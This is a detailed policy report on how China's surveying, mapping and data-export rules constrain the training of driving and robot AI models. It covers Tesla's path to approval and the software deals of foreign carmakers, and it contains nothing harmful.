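Chinese rules require mapmakers to disguise real positions on public maps. The official coordinate system for these maps, GCJ-02 (named after the former national mapping bureau and the year 2002), shifts every point by a distance that varies from place to place and is usually a few hundred metres. Phones still calculate their true position from satellite signals, so a map app in China has to apply the same shift before drawing the user's location. Otherwise, it shows the user several streets away.

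Li describes the wider set of techniques, known as confidentiality processing. Map-makers may delete sensitive sites, remove certain details, reduce the accuracy of coordinates or transform them mathematically. One of the methods is an affine transformation, which can be written as:

x′ = Ax + b

- x is the true position of a point.
- A is a matrix that can slightly stretch, rotate or skew the map.
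- b is a fixed shift.
- x′ is the position that appears on the public map.

If d is the vector from one point to another, the vector between them on the public map is Ad, because b cancels out. If b is 400 metres and A stretches the map by 0.1%, a junction appears about 400 metres from its true place, but the width of a 3.5-metre lane changes by only 3.5 millimetres. GCJ-02 uses a more complicated formula, but it also moves neighbouring points by almost the same amount.

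The offset, like the deletion of coordinates, therefore does little harm to the training of a geotypical model. It matters more to anyone who wants to place an object at its true position, such as a foreign company combining Chinese map data with its own satellite survey.

The mandatory standard on security processing for navigation maps, GB 20263, dates from 2006, before cars recorded their surroundings in bulk. A proposed revision was open for comment in September 2024, accompanied by the Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping's drafting notes for *Basic Requirements for Security Processing of Navigation Electronic Maps* (2024). A second mandatory standard, on the location and time data that connected cars produce, was close to publication in March 2026.

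### A dedicated cloud for car data

In March 2026, a working group led by the Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping completed a draft for comment on how licence holders should secure the clouds that receive car data under the direct-transfer rule. According to the Chinese Society for Geodesy, Photogrammetry and Cartography's drafting notes on dedicated clouds for connected-car data (2026), the draft was needed because existing laws set out principles but no detailed rules for crowdsourced data once it reached the cloud. The notes also report that licensed map-makers vary in their ability to manage cloud risks and that some unlicensed organisations may still be handling the data illegally.

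In the draft, data from a car passes through these steps:

1. The car applies state-approved secrecy processing to its tracks and mapping data before storing them.
2. The car and the cloud verify each other's identity, and the car sends the data in encrypted form.
3. The data arrives in a buffer zone, separate from the main store.
4. The licence holder checks, for example, that the coordinates have gone through the required conversion and that the car recorded only where it was allowed to.
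5. The data moves to long-term storage, and from there to a zone for approved uses.

The licence holder must use servers physically separate from those of other customers, so a virtual private cloud, which separates customers by software, does not qualify. The cloud must also meet the third of the five levels in China's cybersecurity grading scheme and have at least 12 hours of backup power, and its security staff must pass background checks.

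The working group consulted 12 map-makers, carmakers and security companies, and asked the carmakers what they needed from the cloud to train and test their algorithms. But while the draft describes in detail how footage enters the licence holder's system, it does not cover distributing data from the cloud to developers, which is the step that matters most to a carmaker without a licence.

The group's members included Baidu's mapping subsidiary, the carmaker Changan, Tsinghua University and Han Kun itself. The document is a draft society standard, which companies may choose to follow, not a binding national standard. The draft suggests that carmakers and map-makers make compliance a condition when choosing a cloud supplier.

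### Map review and the pilot cities

A finished map still needs government approval. Under the Map Administration Regulations, a reviewer checks each map before publication and gives it an approval number. Only qualified Chinese publishers can apply, and foreign investors cannot own a map publisher. Notice 139 applies the same rule to car maps. Geographic information added to a map later must also go through a security review and an official filing.

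This procedure suits a road atlas, which may change once a year, better than an HD map. If each update has to wait for review, the car uses an old map until then. Duan, Wang and Zuo list real-time updating, crowdsourced collection and sending data through public clouds among the activities for which companies lacked clear rules.

The ministry's answer was to experiment locally. In August 2022 it chose Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Chongqing as pilot cities for HD maps. Shanghai's arrangements show how this works. The Shanghai planning bureau's *Detailed Rules for Map Review in the HD Map Pilot* (2022) let the city review these maps itself, with a municipal surveying inspection station doing the technical checks. The rules distinguish two kinds of map:

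- HD maps serve cars at Level 3 and above, which can drive themselves at least under certain conditions. They may cover only the roads that the city has opened for autonomous-driving tests.
- Driver-assistance maps serve cars below Level 3 and may cover ordinary roads.

The bureau's *Pilot Provisions on the Management of HD Maps* (2022) remain in force until the end of November 2027. In August 2025 the city drew on the pilot to issue wider trial guidelines, the *Guidelines for the Security Management of Surveying and Mapping for Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2025), which also serve as a reference for connected-car projects outside the pilot. The guidelines report good results from crowdsourced updating and faster review, but this is the city's assessment of its own programme and includes no figures for review times.

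Beijing had already begun a pilot, which the ministry approved in 2020. The Beijing planning commission's *Interim Provisions on the Basic Map Pilot for Intelligent Vehicles* begin the pilot on a closed test site of about 43 hectares and certain nearby roads, then extend it to other test roads and finally to more of the city. Any carmaker or research institute registered in China could join, but joint ventures and foreign-owned companies could not do the kinds of surveying closed to foreign investors. Chongqing imposed the same limit in the *Trial Measures for the Management of HD Maps* (2022), four months before Notice 1. The pilots have therefore relaxed the rules on how and where licence holders may work, but not on who can hold a licence. The approach has spread beyond the original six cities to Nanjing, which has its own trial rules.

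### Satellite base stations

Since 1 January 2026 China has also regulated the base stations that make satellite positioning precise. An ordinary receiver can be wrong by several metres, too much for a car choosing between lanes. A base station at a known point compares its true position with the one it calculates from the satellites. Nearby receivers use the difference to correct their own readings, often to within a few centimetres.

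The Ministry of Natural Resources' *Measures for the Administration of Satellite Navigation and Positioning Base Stations* (2025) require a company that builds stations to have a Grade A geodesy licence. A company that offers positioning services to the public needs at least Grade B, although organisations that use a station only for their own monitoring or research are exempt. When construction starts, the builder must file details of the station, its data centre and its security plan, which the authorities then have 20 working days to check.

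The measures treat a station's exact coordinates and the observation data from a network of stations as secret. Live correction data counts as "important data", so sending it abroad requires a security assessment. Users of live corrections have to register under their real names.

Foreign-invested robotaxi operators also depend on Chinese companies for positioning corrections. Geodesy is closed to foreign investors, so these operators cannot build their own networks of stations in China and have to buy corrections from a licensed supplier. The supplier will know who its customers are, and the authorities can inspect the supplier.

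### Delivery robots, drones and humanoids

Notices 1 and 139 apply to "intelligent connected vehicles" and do not mention robots. The Surveying and Mapping Law is broader because it defines surveying and mapping by the activity, so anything that measures and records the shape and position of facilities on the ground could fall within it.

Drones are the clearest case. Aerial photography for surveying is one of the ten licence classes and is closed to foreign investors. This class covers a drone that takes overlapping photographs to build a measured 3D model of a district, but probably not one that films a wedding, although the wedding footage may show the same buildings. Li treats drones and other low-altitude aircraft, like self-driving cars, as part of a trend in which many ordinary machines are starting to do surveying.

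Delivery robots that use the streets are nearly as clear a case. They record kerbs, crossings and building fronts with cameras and often lidar, much as a car does. A regulator could treat the robot as a small driverless vehicle and apply Notice 139 directly, or could rely on the statute alone. A foreign-invested operator would have a further problem, because recording measured street data from a moving machine closely resembles ground mobile measurement. Such a company would be safest working with a licence holder from the start, as carmakers do.

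It is less clear whether the law covers indoor robots. A robot vacuum cleaner measures rooms and stores a floor plan, but calling a sofa or a kitchen a man-made facility on the ground is a stretch. A building fits the definition better, and someone could argue that a detailed interior plan describes part of the building. But the natural reading is that the law concerns what stands on the land, not the contents of a home.

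Lawyers who advise robot makers have so far concentrated on laws other than the Surveying and Mapping Law. *Han Kun Embodied AI Data Compliance and Governance Series (Part 1)* (Chen, Yuan and Li, 2026) includes delivery robots, smart vehicles and inspection machines in embodied AI, and warns that the same robot may face different rules in a home, in a hospital, in a port or on a public road. *Han Kun Embodied AI Data Compliance and Governance Series (Part 2)* (2026) treats room layouts as a privacy matter, and recommends that robots process data on the device and keep remote viewing off by default. Neither article discusses the mapping law, though the second warns that simulation data may contain real maps and building structures. This could mean that the lawyers see little risk for robots under that law, or only that they chose to focus the series on data protection.

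Important data may matter more to robot makers than mapping licences. Chen and colleagues single out industry, energy, ports, medicine and transport as settings where a robot could gather sensitive information about facilities and how they operate. They add that harmless data can become important data when a company combines it. Companies cannot simply look up which data is important, because the authorities have not finished compiling and publishing the official catalogues. The second article leaves the method for identifying important data to a third.

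NavInfo, a licensed map-maker, already has a leading role in setting standards for robot data. Internet Info Agency's *NavInfo Leads Development of Humanoid Robot Data Standards* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the industry ministry's committee on humanoid robots and embodied intelligence chose the company to lead its data working group. The appointment does not bring robot data under the mapping law, but NavInfo knows the licence system well and would gain customers if robot makers needed licensed partners.

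For now, where a robot works probably matters more than what type of robot it is. A humanoid folding laundry in a flat records little that a mapping official would consider geographic. If the same robot unloaded lorries in a port yard, it would record cranes, berths and access roads, so its maker would have good reason to contact a licence holder before recording there.

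## Can the data, or a model trained on it, cross China's border?

A company that records Chinese streets through a licensed partner needs further permission to send the recordings abroad. In February 2026 eight government departments, including those for industry, public security and natural resources, published guidelines on when car data may leave the country. Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data* translates the main text. Street footage must still comply with the mapping rules first, so a foreign developer may do better to train a model in China and export only that, though the law on exporting models is much less clear.

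### How the guidelines identify important data

Export includes remote access as well as sending files. If an engineer in Munich opens a clip stored on a server in Shanghai, the company has exported it.

A company must pass a security assessment before it exports important data, meaning data whose leak or misuse could harm national security or the public interest. To find out whether its data is important, the company looks it up in a set of tables and applies the tests listed beside it. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, count 51 data items and 29 tests. JETRO's *Key Points of the Automotive Data Cross-Border Security Guidelines* (2026), from Japan's trade promotion agency, reproduces the tables. A dataset for training driving software is important data if it meets any one of these tests, among others:

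- It shows a military zone, a defence company, or a Party or government office at county level or above, or allows someone to work out where one is.
- Someone could derive secret or sensitive geographic information by combining and analysing it.
- It reflects the flow of vehicles, people or goods across a prefecture-level area or larger for at least 30 days.
- It shows police work, such as security at a large event or the scene of a traffic accident.
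- At least 100,000 vehicles operating in China collected it.
- It contains at least 2,000 hours of raw real-world video, or someone generated it from such video.
- It contains at least 10 million raw images, or someone generated it from them.

The volume limits are low for a world model. If Wayve had recorded its training video in China, GAIA-2's 14,000 hours would have been seven times the video limit, and GAIA-1's 4,700 hours more than twice the limit. The wording doesn't make clear whether an hour of filming with eight cameras counts as one hour of video or eight. If it counts as eight, one test car would reach the limit after 250 hours. If each video frame counts as an image, a car with eight cameras recording 30 frames a second would reach the limit of 10 million images in less than 12 hours.

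The test for police scenes covers some of the rare footage that developers most want for training. Even a short recording of officers at a crash could count as important data.

The draft that China's Ministry of Transport published in June 2025 already listed simulation files generated by an algorithm or model, but its volume tests counted only original images and video. The final tests also count material generated from those originals. Read literally, that could include a world model's output. If a developer trained a world model on 2,000 hours of Chinese video, footage of imaginary streets generated by the model might need an assessment too.

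Camera footage and test scenes are also tested for important data in the form of faces at least 32 pixels across on their shorter side and number plates at least 16 pixels across on theirs. With a camera 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree view, a face 16 centimetres wide meets the threshold at about 8 metres, and a plate 14 centimetres high meets it at about 15 metres. Most city driving footage would therefore include some important data unless the company blurred it. Duan and colleagues interpret the tests as no longer applying once the company has properly anonymised all the footage. Blurring removes little that a world model needs, because the model learns mostly from how whole cars and people move.

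In research and development, the tests concern technology instead of places. Design documents and source code count as important data if a major state research programme supported the work, or if they match China's lists of controlled technology and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

### Exemptions and the security assessment

The guidelines exempt nine kinds of export from these procedures, but none of the exemptions covers data for training AI. Several concern personal information, for example in buying a car across borders, managing staff or responding to an emergency. Companies may also re-export data they collected abroad, provided that nobody adds Chinese personal information or important data while it is in China. Three exemptions apply only to the car industry and cover security flaws, security incidents and the source code for recall updates. The industry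 ministry explained in February 2026 that the company must have reported or filed the matter with the authorities beforehand.

Companies in free-trade zones can export any data that is not on the zone's restricted list. This helps little with important data in Beijing, because the municipal government's list includes the important data in the 2026 guidelines.

For other important data, the company's Chinese entity assesses the risks, fixes any problems it finds, and then applies to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The application describes the type and volume of the data, but the industry ministry says that companies need not submit the data itself. Companies may not split a dataset to stay below a threshold. Once exports begin, the company must keep a full copy of the outgoing traffic for a week, samples for at least a month and activity logs for at least three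 years.

If the data includes coordinates, images or point clouds that count as surveying data, a note to the guidelines requires the company to get the mapping authorities' approval to provide it abroad, or to pass map review, before applying. Another note requires state-approved secrecy processing for any data with coordinates.

Huld concludes in *China's New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines* that the guidelines contain little that is fundamentally new and that foreign car companies very likely handle important data. The industry ministry says it will update the tests as the technology changes.

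### The 20-second clip at the border

The clip from the eight-camera car, described earlier, would go through these steps:

| Step | With coordinates | Without coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaching the developer | Notice 139 sends it to a licence holder first | The same |
| 2. Secrecy processing | Required for the positions | No positions left to process |
| 3. Surveying approval | Required | Required if the pictures and lidar sweeps still count as surveying data |
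| 4. Important-data tests | The clip could fail on what it shows, or on the size of the dataset it came from | The same tests |
| 5. Security assessment | Required if the clip is important data | The same |

If the clip includes coordinates, it will probably stop at the third step. Duan and colleagues write that companies rarely send surveying data abroad by this route, because licence holders normally have to do all the processing themselves, inside China.

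Deleting the coordinates removes the second step but not necessarily the third, since the note lists images and point clouds as well as coordinates. The clip gets further only if the authorities confirm that they do not need to manage it as surveying data. A blurred clip of a quiet street, from a small test, might then leave without an assessment. A developer needs many more clips to train a world model, and 360,000 of them add up to 2,000 hours, even if the eight cameras count as one.

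The speed and steering readings are the most likely to be allowed out of China. The tables classify a driver's pedal and steering records as important data only if they have been combined with outside images or radar data and also meet a further test. But without the video, the readings are of little use for training a world model.

### Training in China and exporting the model

If a developer trains its model inside China, the footage does not have to cross the border. The developer brings in its software, often with a model it has already trained elsewhere, and continues the training on computers near the licence holder's data. Only the resulting weights need to leave the country. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

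Engineers abroad cannot view the clips on which the model failed, because doing so counts as export. Notice 139 may also bar the developer's own staff in China from seeing raw footage. The developer would have to work from error figures or ask the licence holder's staff to describe what went wrong.

Afterwards, the developer can leave the weights in China and install them in cars sold there. This requires no export and may be enough for a foreign carmaker that wants its driver assistance to work in Shanghai. Tesla, for example, has a training centre in China. A developer has to export the weights only if it wants to use what the model learned from driving in China to improve its cars elsewhere.

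Duan and colleagues note that the guidelines also make an exception for finished cars: an algorithm does not count as an export of parameters if it comes preinstalled in the car and nobody can extract it. A Chinese carmaker can therefore sell cars in Europe with software trained on data from Chinese roads, although sending the same weights to a European laboratory as a file might require an assessment.

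### Federated learning

Federated learning also leaves the data where it is, but trains one model at several sites at once. Each site trains its own copy for a while and sends the updated weights to a coordinator, which averages them and sends the result back for another round:

w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights from two sites, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of training examples at each, and n is the total. If a carmaker has 10,000 hours of training data in China and 30,000 in Germany, the Chinese weights count for a quarter of the average.

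Chen and colleagues, also of Han Kun, recommended both regional training and federated learning in September 2026 as ways for robot makers to reduce the risks of moving data across borders. In the same article, they warned that a company can "provide" data through parameter updates as well as through files. Federated learning would send such updates out of China in every round, perhaps hundreds of times, whereas regional training in China would send weights out once.

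The updates can also reveal training data. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han started with a random image, calculated the update it would produce, and adjusted the image until its update matched the one a site had shared. This recovered the original training images almost exactly. The method worked only on batches of up to eight images, each no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, so it is weak evidence about a driving model whose updates average over thousands of large video clips.

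Averaging the two sites' weights would not hide the Chinese ones. The carmaker knows its German weights, the average and the number of examples at each site, so it can calculate the Chinese weights exactly.

### What Chinese law says about weights

No Chinese rule settles whether a company may export model weights trained on restricted geographic data. Three sets of rules could apply, and each treats weights differently.

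The automotive guidelines list the parameters of driving algorithms as a data item. The June 2025 draft defined these as a driving model's training parameters and weight coefficients, so the term covers weights. In JETRO's table, parameters are important data in any of three cases:

- A major state research programme supported them.
- The work won an award at provincial or ministerial level or above.
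- Their export could affect national scientific and technological security or the competitiveness of the industry.

Duan and colleagues point out that the third test has no catalogue or numerical limit, so companies have to argue each case. A foreign carmaker's ordinary driver-assistance model might pass, but a leading model might not.

None of these tests depends on what the model was trained on. The tables apply the geographic tests to training footage and to the features software extracts from it, such as lane markings and object positions, but not to model weights. A model trained on 10,000 hours of footage from restricted streets therefore appears to face the same tests as one trained on footage from a closed track. But the guidelines also have a catch-all clause covering any other car data that meets the tests, and an official could use it to argue that a particular model lets someone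 work out sensitive locations.

Separate export controls on technology can apply to model weights, source code and remote debugging, according to Chen and colleagues, although using AI does not by itself make a robot a controlled product. The controls can also apply when a Chinese company gives controlled technology to a foreign organisation within China. So a Chinese partner might need a licence to give model weights to a foreign carmaker in Shanghai.

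Surveying law is the least clear of the three. A 2006 regulation defines surveying results as the data, information, maps and related technical materials that surveying produces. Notice 139 counts the processing of street footage as surveying, so model weights could arguably be surveying results that need the same approval as the footage. But the weights of a geotypical model do not describe the shape or position of any particular building, so the argument is much stronger for a geospecific model, which is built to describe a particular place.

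Lawyers seem to consider model weights safer to export than footage. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues advised robot makers to keep raw images in China and send abroad only what they need, such as anonymised statistics, fault codes and "necessary" model parameters. That advice is about personal information, and mapping officials might not agree with it.

### Can a model give back the places it learned from?

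The surveying question matters more because some models are built so that people can recover streets from their weights. Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) introduced the neural radiance field in *NeRF*, a small network that learns a single scene from photographs and can then draw it from new angles. They trained it by giving it the position and direction of each camera and adjusting the weights until its pictures matched the real ones. The weights took up about 5 megabytes, less than the photographs.

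*Block-NeRF* (Tancik, Casser et al., 2022) applied this to the neighbourhood around Alamo Square in San Francisco, an area of roughly 960 by 570 metres. It used about 2.8 million images from 13.4 hours of driving by Waymo's cars to train 35 networks, each for its own part of the area. Together the networks can show the streets from positions where no camera had been. Anyone who has the weights has a detailed 3D record of the neighbourhood, even without any of the original photographs.

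A neural network can also store a place in its weights without producing a map. *Accelerated Coordinate Encoding* (2023), by Brachmann, Cavallari and Prisacariu, then at Niantic, describes a network that takes a picture of a known place and works out where the camera was. It learns a new place in about five minutes and stores it in about 4 megabytes of weights. A rule that controls maps but exempts weights would not cover this network.

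The evidence is different for models that learn from many places, where memorising is a side effect. In the best-known experiment, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the 350,000 images that appeared most often in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption. They looked for captions that kept producing nearly the same picture and found 109 near-copies of training images. Most of these images had appeared at least 100 times in the training data.

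The number is tiny, but the researchers tested only the most likely cases, and the images they recovered were ones repeated in the training data. A test fleet also records the same streets repeatedly, because its cars leave the same depot every morning. If a driving model memorises any streets, it will probably memorise those. Developers can reduce the risk by removing repeated drives before training.

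A world model cannot store most of its training footage. GAIA-2 has 8.4 billion parameters, but its 25 million training clips amount to about 2 trillion numbers after compression, some 240 times as many, even counting only 24 frames from one camera in each clip. A few heavily repeated junctions could still fit. *Frame by Familiar Frame* (Rahman, Perera and Patel, 2024) suggests that video generators may copy their training data more readily than image generators because they usually learn from fewer examples.

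Extracting training data is also easier when the attacker starts from a picture. Carlini and colleagues used only captions, but an attacker could give a driving model a real photograph of a street and have it generate the view round the corner. A developer could run this test before export, on streets in the training data and on similar streets held back from it. If the model generates the unseen parts of the training streets much more accurately, it has memorised those places. China's guidelines do not require such a test for model weights.

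A model can learn locations as well as scenes if its training data includes them. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2024) trained *PIGEON* on street-level photographs from 100,000 places with known locations. Given new photographs from around the world, it placed more than 40% of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the true location. That is far too coarse to target a building, but it shows that removing coordinates from a model's output is not enough to hide locations if the model has learned to associate places with their appearance.

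### American limits on chips and weights

Training in China also requires powerful computers, and the United States limits which chips can go there. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The main measure of a chip is its total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8).

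In January 2026 the department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed, and began to consider them case by case. The change made the H200 available in principle, but not the more powerful B200. The exporter also had to have the chips tested in the United States, and could ship to China no more than half of what it sold to American customers.

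These terms may have changed by the end of 2026. Washington restricted sales of NVIDIA's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. A carmaker that builds a training centre in China therefore cannot be sure it can buy the same chips when it expands.

The United States has placed fewer limits on weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Driving models would have been well below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each code the model processes, so a model with 15 billion parameters, like GAIA-3, would have to process about a million billion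 codes to reach 10²⁶.

Some restrictions remained after that rule ended. Chen and colleagues advise companies in China that use American chips, software, cloud services or technology to check what the item is, who will use it and for what. An exporter may need a licence even if the customer is not on an American blacklist.

Complying with American limits can cause legal trouble in China. A State Council regulation against improper foreign jurisdiction lets the authorities identify a foreign measure as improper and forbid companies to carry it out. Chen and colleagues therefore warn multinationals against having their Chinese operations automatically refuse business whenever head office's sanctions rules call for it. A carmaker whose American supplier requires it to cut off a Chinese partner might first have to ask the Chinese government for consent.

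## Who builds driving and robot AI in China under these rules?

Chinese companies build most of the driving and robot AI in use in China, and several of the largest foreign carmakers there now buy their software from Chinese firms or develop it with them. Tesla has instead spent more than five years adapting its own software to the rules.

### Tesla's data centre and its deal with Baidu

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. Tesla trains it mostly on customers' video, so limits on exporting video from China affect it directly.

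Tesla announced in May 2021 that it would store data from cars sold in mainland China inside the country, and it completed a data centre in Shanghai that October (Lin, 2026). Distrust continued, however, and Fortune (2024) reported that some Chinese officials had barred Teslas from government sites because they feared camera data would leak abroad.

In April 2024, around the time Elon Musk visited Beijing, Tesla's Shanghai-made cars passed a data-security test run by the national carmakers' association and a state cybersecurity centre. The Chinese brands Nio, BYD and Li Auto passed too, so the test did not apply only to foreign carmakers.

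Tesla also reached an agreement with Baidu, whose maps its cars had used for navigation since 2020. According to two people cited in Reuters' *Baidu, Tesla agree on mapping deal for FSD in China, say sources* (2024), Baidu would let Tesla collect data on public roads under Baidu's mapping licence and would supply lane-level navigation. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Tesla could not have qualified to offer FSD without such a partner.

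CNN's *Tesla clears another hurdle to launching full self-driving in China* reported that Baidu later confirmed the navigation service. The service can tell a driver which lane to take before a turn, but it doesn't give Tesla the right to record the street. Access to the licence matters far more for training AI, and the evidence of that access comes from anonymous sources.

### Training on other people's video

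The licence deal did not settle where Tesla could train. In January 2025 Musk said that China would not let Tesla send training video abroad and that the US government would not let it train in China. He called this "a bit of a quandary" (Fortune, 2025). By then Tesla's fleet had driven more than three billion miles with FSD, but its large training computers were in Texas and its Chinese video was in Shanghai.

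Tesla trained its software in simulation on publicly available internet videos of Chinese streets. These videos show Chinese signs, signals and bus lanes, but they normally lack steering and speed readings, so a system learns much less from them about how to drive there.

On 25 February 2025, Tesla released a city-driving feature to Chinese owners who had paid for FSD, though it was less advanced than the American version. Tesla began a month-long free trial in March but stopped it early. AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the rollout as suspended pending regulatory approval.

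Chinese customers criticised the update. Baidu then sent map engineers to Tesla's Beijing office to combine Baidu's lane-marking and traffic-light data with FSD version 13, according to sources cited in The Standard's *Tesla working with Baidu to improve assisted driving system in China*. Yicai Global's *Tesla Reportedly Says Baidu Tie-Up Is on China Map Navigation, Not FSD* noted that Tesla reportedly disputed this and said the cooperation covered only navigation maps. If so, Baidu helped with route planning but not with the driving itself.

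### The training centre and the long wait for approval

Tesla vice president Grace Tao confirmed in February 2026 that the company had opened its own AI training centre in China. According to Gasgoo's *Tesla Establishes AI Training Center in China, Escalating Autonomous Driving Localization Battle*, Tao said the data did not need to leave the country and computing power met current needs, but she gave no figure. National Business Daily (2026) reports that the centre is in Lingang, the Shanghai district where Tesla has its factory.

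Electrek's *Tesla now has AI training capability in China* argues that Tesla could now train on video from its own Chinese cars, which would make Tesla the clearest foreign example of in-country training. Tao did not explain how the footage reaches the training centre under Notice 139's direct-transfer rule. Tesla may have an arrangement with Baidu that satisfies the rule, or it may read the rule narrowly as not covering training video.

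In May 2026 Tesla added China to a public list of 10 countries where FSD was available, but the full version still lacked approval there. People familiar with the matter said the list referred only to the weaker version that some Chinese drivers already had (Ma, 2026, *Tesla's full-blown FSD version not available in China*). At the end of that month, Tesla changed FSD's Chinese name to "Tesla Assisted Driving" at the regulators' request.

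In August a rumour spread on Chinese social media that Tesla had emptied the Shanghai data centre and withdrawn the staff who dealt with officials. Tesla replied that the centre was "operating normally" and that it was speeding up recruitment, and it reported the rumour to the police (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla denies rumors it's abandoning 'Full Self-Driving' push in China*). One reason people believed the rumour was that China was not among the 12 markets where Tesla sold FSD by subscription. National Business Daily found that China was still on a separate list of places where drivers could use the system.

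Tesla began sending version 14 of its driving software to Chinese customers on 4 December 2026. It can handle junctions, roundabouts and motorway ramps under supervision, but the driver has to take over at toll stations. TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) gives the price as 64,000 yuan (about $9,500) and reports that only cars with Tesla's newer onboard computer can receive it. A Chinese representative spoke of "partial approval", according to Zhitong Finance (2026). The day before the rollout, Musk had said that he expected fuller approval within the month. His earlier forecasts included the end of 2024 and early 2026.

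### How much of the delay came from data rules?

The table separates the obstacles by the kind of rule behind them.

| What Tesla lacked | When it got it | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Storage in China for Chinese data | October 2021 | Data |
| A pass in the data-security test | April 2024 | Data |
| A partner with a mapping licence | April 2024, according to Reuters' sources | Mapping |
| Computers in China for training | February 2026 | Data export, together with US chip limits |
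| Permission to release version 14 | December 2026, in part | Vehicle approval |

Data and mapping rules were the main constraint on Tesla in China up to February 2026. Tesla could still sell a city-driving feature, which it released a year before the training centre opened. But the rules left it training on second-hand video, which probably made the feature worse.

The known data obstacles were gone after February 2026, but Tesla waited another ten months. Vehicle approval best explains this part of the delay, because none of the steps reported before the December release concerns mapping. Han (2026), writing for the People's Daily app, describes the release as an ordinary software update that went through internal tests, road trials, and then filing and review under China's rules for over-the-air car updates.

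The separation isn't perfect, because the regulators did not publish their reasons and may have wanted evidence that the software had learned Chinese roads before they approved it. In that case, the data rules also caused some of the later delay. Trade politics may have mattered too. Caixin's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Update Revives China Rollout Speculation* (2026) linked May's rollout hopes to Musk's trip to China with President Trump.

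Vehicle rules don't fully explain the gap between Tesla and its rivals either, because Chinese carmakers have to file their updates too. In the first nine months of 2026, 40% of new cars sold in China could follow a navigation route with driver assistance, up almost 16 percentage points from a year earlier, according to figures Han quotes from the Chinese car engineers' society. Either regulators were more cautious with Tesla, or its software took longer to satisfy them.

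Tesla's sales in China fell 15% in the first ten months of 2026, to 389,905 cars, while electric-car sales as a whole fell 4.7%. Price and competition from newer models could explain Tesla's steeper fall just as well as the missing software could.

### Foreign carmakers that use Chinese software

In 2022 Volkswagen's software company, Cariad, agreed to form a joint venture with Horizon Robotics, a Beijing maker of driving chips and software. Volkswagen planned to invest about €2.4 billion, and Cariad took 60% of the venture, now called Carizon. In 2023 Volkswagen also paid about $700 million for just under 5% of the carmaker Xpeng so that the two could develop cars together.

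Carizon, which is 60% owned by Volkswagen, cannot get a navigation licence because it is a joint venture with a foreign investor, so it has to work through a company that has one. Volkswagen's stake gives it a share in the software and engineers who learn to build it, but not 60% of the footage.

Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Toyota have bought driving systems from Momenta, a Chinese software company in which Mercedes and Toyota have also invested. Toyota's joint venture with the carmaker GAC put Momenta's software in the bZ3X, an inexpensive electric car that went on sale in 2025, and Mercedes used it in the Chinese version of the electric CLA. BMW announced in July 2025 that it would develop driver assistance with Momenta for its new generation of cars in China.

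A buyer avoids nearly all the difficulties that Tesla faced, because the supplier handles the training centre, Chinese video and mapping partnership, but it also learns the least. If the supplier's model improves with data from every customer's cars, a BMW on a Shanghai ring road may help improve a system that Toyota will sell.

The third column below follows from Notice 139, not from the companies' contracts, which are private.

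| Route | Example | Who should hold the raw street footage | What the foreign carmaker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own software, adapted in China | Tesla | A licence holder, probably Baidu if Reuters' sources are right | Its software, and the models it trains in China |
| Joint venture with a Chinese software firm | Volkswagen and Horizon | A licence holder that works for the venture | A share of the venture and its software |
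| Purchase of a Chinese system | Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Toyota | Momenta or a licence holder that works with it | The right to use the finished system |

The foreign carmaker does not lawfully control the raw street footage on its own in any of these routes. Only carmakers that buy their driving AI have also given up the model. Tesla shows that a foreign company can keep its model if it is willing to pay for a second training centre and wait.

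### What a mapping licence is worth

A company with a navigation licence can charge carmakers for storing, processing and supplying the footage that their cars record. Chinese licence holders include some of the country's largest technology firms, and several of them now develop AI for cars or robots:

- Baidu has a licensed mapping business, a robotaxi service and a cloud company. It can record a street, store the footage and train on it without an outside partner. Its cloud company also sells data collection and labelling to robot makers.
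- Amap, the map company owned by Alibaba, has built a robot model called ABot-M0.5. The model predicts the future state of a scene along with the actions that lead to it, and Amap used recordings from real robots to match the two.
- NavInfo sells maps to carmakers and now sells data services to robot makers too.
- Huawei has had a navigation licence since 2019, and supplies driving systems to several Chinese car brands. AsiaOne names these brands, along with BYD, among those that expanded city driving while Tesla waited.

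The evidence that the licence made these companies strong in AI is mixed. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei also have huge computing budgets and many engineers, and would probably be strong without a licence. Amap trained its robot model on data from robots handling objects, little of which would concern a mapping regulator. Momenta succeeded with foreign carmakers because they judged its software good enough to buy.

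A Chinese carmaker without a navigation licence faces the same direct-transfer rule as a foreign one, and depends on a licensed partner for access to the data its own cars collect. Unlike a foreign rival, it can try to acquire a licence, as Xpeng did in 2021 by buying Jiangsu Zhitu, a small map-maker that held one. Volkswagen, as a foreign investor, could not have made the same purchase.

Licence holders can extend their role into robots, as NavInfo has. Since July 2026 it has led a humanoid-robot data group. Internet Info Agency reports that the group, headed by NavInfo's chief executive, Cheng Peng, is to write a common framework of data standards for the industry. Cheng wants companies to treat data as an asset instead of a cost, and to stop keeping it in separate stores.

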